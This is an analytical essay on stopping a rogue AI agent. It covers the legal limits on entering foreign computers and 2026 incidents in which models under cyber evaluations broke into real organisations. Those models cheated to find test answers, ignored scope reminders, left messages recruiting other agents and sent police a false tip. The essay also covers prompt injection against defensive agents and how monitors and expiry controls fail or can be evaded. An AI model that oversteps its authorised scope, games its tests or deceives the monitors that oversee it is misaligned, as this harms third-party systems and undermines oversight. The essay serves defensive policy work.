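The program may target only a "foreign group" that commits cyber-enabled crime against the United States or Americans and does not belong to a foreign government. Baker McKenzie's *United States president authorizes private sector cyber operations program* (2026) gives ransomware, fraud and impersonation scams as common examples. The White House fact sheet that accompanied the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, also discusses only crime by people.

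A rogue agent with no one behind it almost certainly falls outside this definition. A thousand copies of one model might look like a group, but American criminal law has no way to treat a program as an offender. It would also be hard to call such an agent "foreign". If it escaped from a company in California and ran on servers in twelve countries, it would have no obvious nationality, and any origin it had would be American. The memorandum tells officials to assume that a group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, but this doesn't help, because the assumption is about who controls a group, not whether one exists.

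If a foreign gang released the agent, the gang would fit the definition, and the directors could probably approve an operation against the servers it used to run the agent. Their authority would be less certain if the gang lost control of the agent. The agent would then be the product of a crime rather than part of a criminal group, and most of the computers hosting it would belong to victims. Many of the computers best suited to hosting it would also be off limits, because American companies own a large share of the world's AI chips. The duty to stop covers an American company's servers even when they are in Ireland or Singapore.

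The president could fix the definition problem by amending the memorandum to include software that no one controls. The amendment would not change foreign hacking laws or settle how an American court would read the CFAA's exception.

### Britain, Japan and Europe

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is at least as strict with companies as American law. Unauthorized access is a crime whatever the motive and carries up to two years in prison, while impairing a computer can carry up to ten. The act applies if either the intruder or the computer is in Britain, so it covers a British firm that patches servers abroad. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defense for researchers who find and report security holes. That defense might not protect someone who also fixed a hole on a stranger's machine.

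British police and intelligence agencies can interfere with computers if they have a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. In most cases a judicial commissioner must approve the warrant beforehand, but in an emergency the commissioner can review it afterwards. The emergency procedure is useful against a fast-moving agent because it saves time at the start but keeps the check.

Japan has gone further than Britain in giving officials explicit powers to act against attacking servers. Its active cyber defense legislation, passed in May 2025, lets designated police officers access a computer involved in an attack and neutralize the threat, even if the computer is abroad. They can do this when the need is urgent and inaction would risk serious harm to people or property. An independent commission must normally approve first, but if there is no time, officers notify it afterwards. They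 must also consult the foreign minister about a computer overseas. The government planned to bring these powers into use during 2026.

The police part of the Japanese law fits a rogue agent better than the American memorandum does, because it depends mainly on the danger rather than on finding a criminal group. The military part fits less well, because it lets the prime minister order the Self-Defense Forces to help against especially organized and planned attacks by someone outside Japan, and an agent acting for itself may not count as "someone". Neither part lets private companies break into computers or authorizes officials to patch every vulnerable machine in case an attack comes.

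European Union law sets a minimum that member states can exceed. A 2013 directive requires them to criminalize intentionally accessing a computer without permission, at least when the intruder gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, encourages governments to promote "active cyber protection", but its preamble describes this as a defensive strategy that excludes offensive measures. Policing and national security remain mostly with the member states, so the EU could not deploy its own agent to hunt rogue ones under these laws.

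In Germany, it is a crime to get past a computer's protection to reach its data, or to alter data without permission. A defender might invoke a general rule of criminal law that justifies an otherwise illegal act if it averts a present danger, protects a much weightier interest than it harms and is an appropriate means. This argument would be weak for patching a server that might become a target next month, but much stronger if an agent was about to use the server to attack a hospital and nobody could reach the owner.

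German authorities already have a power that comes unusually close to legal remote clean-up. Since 2021, the federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, has been able to order large telecom providers to send commands that remove specific, named malware from infected systems. An agent that kept changing its code might be hard to name precisely enough, and the power does not cover patching systems in advance. The governing parties agreed in 2025 to expand active cyber defense within constitutional limits, and Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt has since sought powers for federal authorities to disrupt attackers' servers, including ones abroad. The constitutional limits matter because preventing danger is mainly the job of the police of Germany's 16 states.

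### What one state may do inside another

A state that acts on a server abroad also has to consider international law. The best-known guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of international lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia. It contains 154 rules with commentary. It does not bind governments, and they disagree with parts of it.

A state has sovereignty over its territory, including the computers there. The manual's experts agreed that a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage in another country, and they generally accepted that a loss of function can also be enough. They could not agree about smaller effects, which would include a patch that leaves a server working normally. A forced shutdown is much closer to a violation. An operation can also violate sovereignty by doing a job reserved for the other government,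 such as policing. Under this reasoning, the FBI could violate Japan's sovereignty by cleaning a server there without Japan's consent, even if the clean-up went perfectly.

Governments differ on how much sovereignty forbids. Britain has argued since 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle and does not create a separate ban on cyber operations. Germany accepts such a ban but said in 2021 that operations with negligible effects do not violate it. A British agency that patched a German server might therefore be able to defend its action under either view.

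Consent from the other state removes the problem. Without it, a state needs a justification, and the manual discusses two that might apply.

Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking its obligations. They must be proportionate. If China or Russia released an agent and kept directing it, the victim state could take countermeasures, but it could not if nobody were directing the agent, because no state would have broken an obligation.

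The host country may still break international law by ignoring the agent. Under the manual's rule on due diligence, a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for cyber operations that seriously harm other states' rights. Once it knows about an agent on servers in its territory, it has to take all feasible measures to stop the harm. Most of the experts did not think it had to monitor its networks in advance, so a government that had never heard of the agent would not be breaking the rule. If the government knew and refused to act, a victim state might take countermeasures in response. Some governments, including the American and British ones, have been reluctant to accept this duty as binding law in cyberspace.

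The plea of necessity best fits an agent that no state controls, because it depends on the danger and does not require anyone to have done wrong. A state may invoke it against a grave and imminent peril to one of its essential interests, if the operation is the only way to protect that interest. The state doesn't need to have identified the attacker, which matters when officials can't yet tell a rogue agent from a foreign army's hackers. In 2024, the expert panel whose work led to Japan's law discussed necessity as a justification for acting on servers abroad.

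However, the conditions are strict. The operation must not seriously damage another state's essential interests, which would rule out a hunter likely to disrupt a foreign power grid. Digital vermin would also be hard to justify under this condition, because nobody could predict whose computers they would slow down. The state responsible for the operation may also have to compensate the owners of affected computers for their losses.

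Under the general law of state responsibility, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the emergency. This could be a problem for the United States, where many of the most capable models come from. The countries most able to fight a rogue agent are also the most likely to face this objection. A government could probably still plead necessity if it had merely failed to foresee an escape, but perhaps not if it had known about a serious flaw in a company's containment and done nothing.

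Necessity also doesn't justify patching foreign machines before a rogue agent exists. A peril isn't imminent merely because it would be catastrophic, and defenders can usually reduce it another way, by patching machines with their owners' consent. Intrusion is therefore easiest to justify legally late in an outbreak, even though the mathematical case for patching is strongest early.

Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. The channel could affect how these rules apply in practice, though it does not permit either country to enter the other's computers. If the United States used it to report an agent on Chinese servers, China could no longer claim not to know about the agent, and it could consent to an operation or shut the servers down itself. A state that had such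 a channel and did not try it would also find it harder to argue that breaking in was the only way to stop the agent.

### A firm patches one server abroad

Suppose an American security firm finds a GPU server that belongs to a small engineering company in Germany. The server has an old security hole, and a rogue agent is using the same hole elsewhere. The firm emails the company, hears nothing for a day, and sends its own AI agent in through the hole. The agent installs the manufacturer's patch without breaking anything and leaves.

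The firm has probably broken American law, because its agent entered the server without authorization and read information on it. The 2015 act does not protect the firm, because the server's owner did not consent. The Justice Department might well decline to prosecute such a careful fix, particularly if the firm documented what it had done. A German prosecutor could decide separately under German law. The firm's best defense there is necessity, but the rogue agent had not reached the server, and the firm could have contacted the BSI or the hosting company.

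On these facts, international law would place few limits on the firm itself, because the rules on sovereignty mostly bind states.

| Change to the case | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The owner agrees first | Lawful, if the firm does only what the owner agreed to |
| The US government directs the firm under the August memorandum | The German owner is not a criminal group, so the program does not cover the patch, and the United States becomes responsible for it under international law |
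| The rogue agent already runs on the server and is attacking hospitals | Necessity becomes a serious argument for the firm in Germany and for a state under international law, but the firm's position under the CFAA changes little |
| German authorities act instead | No breach of sovereignty, but they need a power under German law, and existing powers suit removal better than patching |
| The server is in the United States and the FBI acts | Rule 41 could support removing an agent from damaged machines in five or more districts, but not patching a healthy server |

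Government direction has a drawback that is easy to miss in the second row. The more control the US government has over a company's operation, the stronger the company's claim to the law enforcement exception at home. But that control also makes the United States answerable to Germany for the intrusion, so a patch that might have led to a quiet complaint against one firm leads instead to a dispute between two governments.

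## Could defenders keep such agents under control?

The most obvious objection to sending agents onto other people's computers is that defenders might end up with a second agent they cannot control. It might go beyond its task, be hijacked, break the computers it enters, or keep running after its makers tell it to stop. In 2025, Vermeer doubted that such an agent could be both strong enough to defeat a rogue one and safe enough to trust, but he had little evidence. There is more evidence now, because several organizations' tests went wrong in 2026 and AI models broke into real computers.

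### What happened in 2026

In July, OpenAI announced that its models had got out of a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a British test in which agents targeted real people. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added some milder cases, a few of them on US government websites.

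| Models and tester | Instructions | What the models did | Time until the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models, Anthropic | Retrieve secret data from a fictional target, in a simulation with no internet access | Broke into real organizations' systems | Up to about seven months |
| An internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | Develop working attacks on flawed software in a sealed environment | Ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied private data | About a week |
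| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI | Solve a hacking challenge, with internet access and no rule against involving outsiders | Took 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs | Up to three days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | Carry out example tasks on random web pages, within certain rules | Sent police an invented tip about a murder | 72 days |

Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

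Anthropic at first blamed the test more than the models. A misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines connected to the internet. Since the instructions said there was no connection, Anthropic thought the models arguably had reasonable grounds to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

Anthropic revised its July explanation in September. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from that run in isolation, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic now blames recklessness in pursuit of the task and "biased reasoning", in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The September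 explanation is more convincing because it rests on experiments, whereas in July Anthropic mostly took the models' stated beliefs at face value.

OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers to their test online, and reasoned that Hugging Face might have them. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the company's network. Training had also rewarded the main model for similar shortcuts. AISI gives a similar explanation, that a persistent agent with a very hard task tries routes its operators never intended, but adds that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

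Detection was poor for organizations that specialize in AI. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. A week later, responders found that agents had taken over a shared software service. They closed that route and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

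### Why the companies' reassurance does not cover a hunter

Most of these models ran without the filters that companies put on their public products. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the company's three main incidents. OpenAI says much the same about its own filters.

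This is good news for customers, but it does not help with a hunter/killer AI. A hunter's job is to break into computers, so its makers would have to remove the same filters and give it instructions similar to those in these tests. The 2026 incidents are therefore better evidence about hunters than about ordinary AI products, even though no one was trying to build a hunter.

OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and tools from its commercial coding product, and models' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. Those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm, and a hunter's makers could include similar ones. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

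A hunter's makers could tell it whether the internet was real, but it would still have to make other judgments that it could get wrong if it read the evidence with a bias, such as whether an unfamiliar program is a rogue agent or the owner's own model. Claude Opus 4.7 made a mistake of this kind. It knew that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company was reachable from the test network and had the same name as the fictional target. It almost never checked this assumption. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that no one had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

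### Rules have gaps, and models drift from them

The false murder tip shows how hard it is to write rules for situations nobody has imagined. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The rules did not forbid filling in a form, and when the model came across a police page about an unsolved killing, it wrote in as a possible witness. It sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police system had filed the notification as spam, so little harm came of it. An agent hunting rogue ones would meet systems far stranger than a web form, so its rules would be even harder to write.

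Even a complete rule may not restrain an agent for long. Anthropic replayed points in the Mythos 5 run just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one step of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three steps did. The other incidents that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

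These replays began with a model that was already misbehaving, so a clear rule at the start might work better. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the instructions had said which systems were in scope. But Claude's runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and a hunter would have to keep to its limits for at least that long while an opponent tried to confuse it.

Newer models do better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would attack a real company. A 30% rate would still be far too high for a program running on thousands of other people's machines.

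### Turning a defensive agent against its user

An attacker can sometimes take control of an AI agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document or piece of code that the agent reads. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, a research institute, demonstrated this on popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked the agents to check untrusted open-source code for security problems, which companies often advertise as a defensive use of AI. Instructions hidden in the material made the agents run an attacker's commands on the user's computer, despite the agents' existing safeguards.

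AI Now argues that no one can fix this in the model, because current models can't distinguish data from instructions. It recommends keeping agents out of cyber defense, national security and critical infrastructure. It argues that giving them less freedom would reduce the risk but not remove it, and that human supervisors under time pressure tend to approve whatever the agent proposes.

The demonstration shows that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a careful user. The recommendation seems too broad, because it would rule out much of the repair work that has already closed security holes. An agent that reads code in a sealed environment, with no passwords and no access to other systems, has little for an attacker to steal, and a person can check its patch before anyone uses it.

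But AI Now's warning applies fully to a hunter. By its criteria, an agent is dangerous if it reads untrusted data and can also run code or reach sensitive systems. A hunter would do both on every machine, and the rogue agent could have written much of what the hunter reads there. Rogue agents may not need to be taught to plant instructions for a hunter. In AISI's test, an agent tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them.

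Dave Gerry, head of the security company Bugcrowd, expects attacks on companies' agents to become the most common way in. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* points out that many recent cases instead involved agents acting in ways nobody intended. That is a fair caution about his forecast, though OpenAI's incident somewhat blurs the distinction between attacks and unintended behavior. Its agents left notes for one another, which OpenAI concluded helped draw other agents away from their assigned work, although no agent had to hack another.

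### Breaking things, and failing to stop

Agents can do a lot of damage by accident. In early July, OpenAI's agents used the company's shared software service so heavily that it went down, much as Welchia's downloads had clogged the Navy's network. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave its target a network address that clashed with another machine's. According to SecurityWeek, this disabled the target and made the exercise impossible to complete.

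The model then tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from quitting, and it went on to break into outside systems. Anthropic later tested the effect of letting a model quit, using the internal model from another incident in which the target had also gone down. The researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It quit within four steps in every trial that started when the target disappeared, and within ten steps in 40% of trials that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real. An agent that can give up is less useful against a stubborn opponent, but the option to quit seems a simple safeguard to add to any defensive agent.

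None of these reports describes a model that refused an order to shut down, but people gave the order late. AISI's staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of seeing the alert. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, the company believed it had shut down all work with the main model's family, but it then found one more version running on 29 July.

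Stopping an agent also does not remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI could rebuild the affected systems because it owned them. If a government's hunter had left passwords or back doors on strangers' computers, the government would need to find those computers again and get back into them to remove what was left, or persuade the owners to remove it.

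### What agents on live networks may do alone

Companies already use AI agents to defend their own networks, though fairly cautiously. In Salesforce's *Spy vs. Spy at Machine Speed*, Greg Notch of the security company Expel says that agents do as much of the investigation as possible. Automation may then take small steps, such as resetting the identity check on a laptop, while people review some of the work. Kelly McCracken, a security executive at Salesforce, wants a person to trigger any action that could cause an outage. A colleague, Doug Miller, says that agents' actions should be reversible.

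The agents are still useful despite these limits. McCracken says the company once had a week or more to patch a vulnerability and now has less than an hour. Its agent searches its systems for a new vulnerability, ranks the risk and recommends a fix. Iain Mulholland, the company's chief information security officer, says the big gain from agents is fixing vulnerabilities faster, and that finding them was never the hardest part of the job.

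Salesforce sells AI agents, and the article gives no error rates. Anyone deciding whether to let such an agent act alone would need to know how often it shuts down a healthy system. The arrangement also depends on the defender owning the network. A company can undo its agent's mistake in minutes because the affected employee knows which department to call, but the owner of a server outside the company's network would not know whom to contact.

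### What the limits would cost

Defenders could restrict an agent to a narrow task. The narrowest version is a fixed command that deletes one known file, which is roughly what the police have used. A program like that can't decide to attack a new target, but it also can't respond if the rogue agent moves the file. An agent restricted to a list of permitted machines can use more of its skill, but it has to leave the rogue agent alone on any machine that isn't listed.

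Something outside the model should enforce the list, because reminders quickly lost their effect. On its own network, a defender can block connections to any address not on the list, though OpenAI's agents got around such blocks through the shared service. On a stranger's computer, the agent's own instructions may be the only barrier.

Human approval slows the response, and the delay depends on what people approve. The detector in the earlier example raised about 11,000 alarms across 10 million machines. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 915 hours, or an eight-hour day for around 115 people. In those eight hours, a rogue agent that doubled every hour would grow 256-fold, while one that doubled every three days would grow by about 8%. Approving each machine separately is therefore practical against a slow outbreak but nearly useless against a fast one. Approving a single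 tested command for use on many machines is much quicker, though any mistake in it then affects all of them. AI Now warns that reviewers who see thousands of alarms a day may stop reading them properly.

Limiting the length of agents' runs would have prevented some of the harm in 2026. Mythos 5 published the malicious package after about 1,400 of the 1,881 actions in its run, so a limit of 1,000 actions would have ended the run first. OpenAI also found that the longer its agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board. But agents also solve hard problems by working long and persistently, and removing a well-hidden opponent would be a hard problem.

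A rogue agent that controls the machine could also exploit an expiry date by setting the clock forward to switch the hunter off early. Defenders could instead have the hunter run only while it keeps receiving fresh permission from them. If they stopped sending it, every working copy would stop without needing a stop order. The rogue agent could then defeat the hunter by cutting its connection. Both methods make the hunter easier to beat, but that may well be acceptable, since a hunter that stops too soon does less harm than one that never stops.

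Vermeer considered having a second AI supervise the hunter. Anthropic's tests offer some support for this. Its new monitors, which watch a model as it works and can block its actions, reliably caught the behavior in these incidents. Another set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A supervisor should therefore judge what the hunter does and give little weight to its stated reasons. It would also need either a constant connection to the hunter or room to run on the same machine, and a TV box can't provide either.

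The strictest limit is to run agents only on the defender's own hardware. There they could study a captured copy of the rogue agent, look for its weaknesses and write a removal tool, which people would test and owners or police would install. The defender would keep its logs, backups and off switch, but couldn't adapt on the spot. It also couldn't reach a machine whose owner does nothing, unless the police have the power to act. Using its own hardware would not be enough, because OpenAI's agents also started out on the company's machines. The defender would need much better isolation and monitoring than OpenAI had in July.

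### Does a defensive agent need to copy itself?

Defenders usually don't need agents that copy themselves. The French gendarmes removed Retadup without a self-copying program, and company patching systems don't need one either. Copying helps mainly with computers that the defender cannot contact from outside, such as those behind a company's firewall, but the defender is also least able to see what the copies are doing on those computers.

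Copying also makes small faults worse. Suppose that a defensive program has an expiry date, that the number of copies doubles n times, and that a fraction p of new copies have a damaged expiry check. Faulty copies pass the damage on, so the share of faulty copies at the end is

1 − (1 − p/2)ⁿ

Seventeen doublings turn one agent into about 131,000. If the fault rate p is one in 10,000, about 110 of them will keep running past their expiry date. Only these will be left after the others shut down, and ten more doublings would bring their number to more than 110,000. If a central server had installed the same number of programs directly, with the same fault rate, about 13 would be faulty and none could spread.

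Defenders could prevent most accidental damage by having each copy check a digital signature and refuse to run if its code had changed. Digital vermin could not easily use this safeguard, because Vermeer expects them to modify themselves to survive, and each modification would break the signature.

If the defenders' agents can change as they copy themselves, natural selection would also favor copies that spread faster, hide better from owners or ignore stop orders. A copy that spent its time fighting the rogue agent would leave fewer descendants than one that only copied itself, unless its makers found a way to make copying depend on success in the fight. Without that link, the defenders' agents might become steadily better at occupying computers and worse at fighting the rogue agent.

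A ban on self-copying would remove most of this problem, but not all, because agents can pass on bad habits without copying their code. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents, which AISI had started separately, found the messages and reused the accounts.

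## What can cut a rogue agent off without breaking into anything?

The companies that supply a rogue agent's electricity, internet connection or rented cloud machines can cut it off without breaking into anything, because they own the equipment or have a contract with the customer. They can usually undo a mistake by reopening an account or reconnecting a line. But each of these measures misses some agents, and several are only proposals.

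| Measure | Who acts | Which agents it misses | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on people who rent compute | Cloud companies | Agents on stolen accounts or hijacked machines | Companies' own checks; a general US requirement is only proposed |
| Closing accounts | Cloud and model providers | Agents running open-weight models on other hardware | Companies can do this now |
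| Checks on money and work | Payment firms and online work platforms | Agents that steal compute or have a human helper | Banks check identities; stronger checks on work platforms are proposed |
| Blocking traffic | Internet providers and other network operators | Agents that change addresses or resemble ordinary customers | In use against botnets |
| Warning owners | Governments and internet providers | Agents on devices whose owners ignore the warning | In use, for example in Japan |
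| Emergency shutdown | Data center operators | Agents outside data centers | Operators can cut the power; plans for rogue AI are mostly proposals |

### Checking who rents the machines

Some companies have rented out servers with eight top GPUs without asking who the customer was. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. As of March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the proposal as not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*).

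Cloud companies still seem to face no general requirement to screen their customers. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to renew his call on December 8 for a law requiring cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behavior. The main concern is Chinese access to American compute. Microsoft could also afford such checks more easily than its smaller rivals, which is a reason to examine the details closely but not to reject the idea.

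A narrower US rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centers that provide a lot of compute to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them.

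The US export rule on remote access to GPUs would rarely apply to a rogue agent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed in export law. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU, is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. An agent running one copy of a top open model would need about 16. The rule also would not apply if the agent posed as a US company.

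*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes strong identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, at cloud companies, online financial services and work platforms such as Upwork. These checks are closer to what defenders need and would cover small customers as well as large ones, but every honest customer would lose some privacy.

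An identity check only establishes who opened an account. An agent could steal the login details of a customer who passed every check, or pay a person to sign up, so cloud companies also have to watch for accounts that suddenly behave differently.

### Closing accounts faster than the agent opens them

A cloud company that finds a rogue agent on a rented machine can switch the machine off within minutes. It can also keep a copy of the disk, which might help other companies recognize the agent. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI can cut off an agent that uses the company's model through a paid API. An agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't depend on such access, so it loses only the rented machine and may have others elsewhere.

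Identity checks and account closures don't have to be perfect. Suppose each account helps the agent open new accounts at a rate of *a* per day and lasts *L* days before a provider closes it. Each account then leads to *a* × *L* new ones, and the agent eventually runs out of accounts if this number stays below 1.

Suppose a rogue agent uses each account to gain 0.3 new ones a day (*a*), and each account lasts 10 days (*L*), about as long as companies typically take to notice an ordinary intrusion. Each account then leads to three more. If identity checks halve *a* and better monitoring halves *L*, each account leads to 0.75 more, and the total shrinks. The value of *a* is a guess, but the calculation shows why moderate improvements in both can succeed where a large improvement in one might not. The calculation also assumes that all providers take part. An agent will move to the ones that don't,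 so companies need to warn each other when they close an account.

Payment firms can reduce *a* by making it harder for the agent to pay. No model in AISI's 2025 tests got past a bank's identity checks, though newer ones may do better. Work platforms can take away a source of income. Barnett and colleagues also suggest publicity campaigns to ask people not to cooperate with rogue AIs. These would cost little, but someone doing odd jobs online may not know that the client is an AI. None of these measures affects an agent that steals all its compute.

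### Disconnecting machines and warning their owners

An internet provider can block traffic to a known address or disconnect a customer whose computer is attacking others, without changing anything on the computer. An agent whose model weights are stored on that computer would keep running, but it couldn't use that connection to spread, earn money or attack anyone. The provider may disconnect innocent people, since several customers can share an address. An agent can also evade the block by moving to a new address or sending its traffic through someone else's router.

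Barnett suggests that providers could look for data transfers typical of an AI model being trained across many sites, though he expects that skilled opponents could disguise them. Providers might use a similar method to look for a large model running across many homes. But they would have to inspect the traffic patterns of millions of customers, and an agent that fits on one machine wouldn't produce these transfers.

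Owners can often fix a device themselves once they know it has a problem. Under Japan's NOTICE scheme, which began in 2019, a government-backed research institute tests whether devices on Japanese networks accept easily guessed passwords, and internet providers warn the owners of those that do. Logging in to a stranger's device would normally be illegal, so Japan's parliament first passed an exemption. That makes NOTICE a borderline example of acting without breaking in, though it leaves the repair to the owner.

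Warnings work best before an agent arrives, when owners still have weeks to respond. They do little for a device that can't be updated, unless the owner is willing to replace it. A provider could also disconnect the device until the owner acts, which would get the attention of someone who ignores letters. Disconnecting a medical monitor would be harsh, so the provider would have to make exceptions.

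### Preparing to switch off a data center

Switching off a data center is technically simple, but deciding quickly to do it is hard, because other customers depend on the same building and the evidence may be poor. Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that there were no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that AI companies write down who must be told and when, and hold regular exercises. They also want governments to consider making incident reports mandatory and to keep track of compute.

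In July 2026, OpenAI overlooked a running model for six days, which supports the case for practice. A data center operator with thousands of outside customers would have more to search and would know less about what it was searching. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

Gruetzemacher proposes making some responses automatic, like trading halts on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. He thinks operators could install these "circuit breakers" now without much political difficulty, and recommends them mainly for accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow. Against an AI that deliberately resists control, he prefers measures that people authorize and escalate step by step, because such an AI adapts.

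This distinction may be too sharp for a single data center. An agent that knew the circuit breaker's threshold could stay just below it or trip the breaker on purpose to cause disruption. Even so, automatically disconnecting a few suspicious machines causes little disruption, and people can decide afterwards whether to cut the power to the building. Disconnecting first also lets investigators examine the machines' memory, which a power cut would erase.

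Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to approve drastic measures when they know the harm will be manageable. A hospital that can work for a day without its cloud provider therefore makes it easier for officials to order a shutdown that stops a rogue agent, even if the hospital prepared for other reasons.

The technology for cutting off a rogue agent is mostly ready. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis see no technical obstacle to restricting chips at the data center level, for example with kill switches. But they judge that controls built into chips and monitoring of consumers' computers lack even working prototypes. Defenders are therefore best equipped where they already have the most authority.

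Governments have begun to put some of this into law and guidance. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, list California's Senate Bill 53 among recent legal frameworks that address loss of control. In China, a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

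### Do defenders need AI to stop a fast attack?

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who writes as MalwareTech and stopped WannaCry's encryption in 2017, argued in September 2026 that defenders should stop fighting AI with AI. He writes that attacks have moved at machine speed for decades. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day in 1988, and the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in 2003. Language models are very slow compared with these worms.

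He is right about speed. At Slammer's rate, a worm would go from infecting one in a million machines to infecting 1% of them in under two minutes. An agent that needs an hour for each copy would take more than half a day. But Slammer infected almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes, before people could do much about it, so it is a poor example of defenders stopping a worm without AI. It better supports fixing vulnerabilities beforehand.

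Hutchins mostly recommends defenses that don't require breaking into anything. He says companies should store passwords where an intruder can't reach them, give each account only the access it needs, and stop office computers from connecting directly to one another. An alarm that is nearly always right should automatically disconnect the machine and lock the account. He points out that a company can reconnect a computer but can't undo a successful ransom attack. Much of the delay today comes after the alarm, while people discuss what to do, and an AI that reads alarms faster doesn't shorten that discussion. According to CrowdStrike figures he cites, criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or to higher access.

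Patches and blocking rules work less well against an agent that can change its approach. Slammer and WannaCry each depended on a particular flaw, so one patch or blocking rule worked against every copy. An agent can try another flaw when the first is patched or blocked, as OpenAI's agents did within a day. But limits on what an intruder can do after getting in still apply whichever flaw it used. If a compromised office computer can't reach the GPU servers, the agent has to find another way to them, and each attempt may set off an alarm.

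Hutchins also cites AISI's test of Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt cost an estimated $2,500 to $12,500, and Hutchins notes that a criminal could hire several people for the price of one success. This is weak reassurance about a rogue agent, because the model completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps on average, its results were still improving as its budget grew, and Anthropic has since built stronger models. An agent running on stolen GPUs also wouldn't pay for its attempts.

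His advice is therefore good for companies, including most owners of GPU servers, though he goes too far in treating AI attackers as a distraction. His advice does little for the owner of a TV box, who has no security team and no internal network to divide up.

### Text on a website that makes an agent stop

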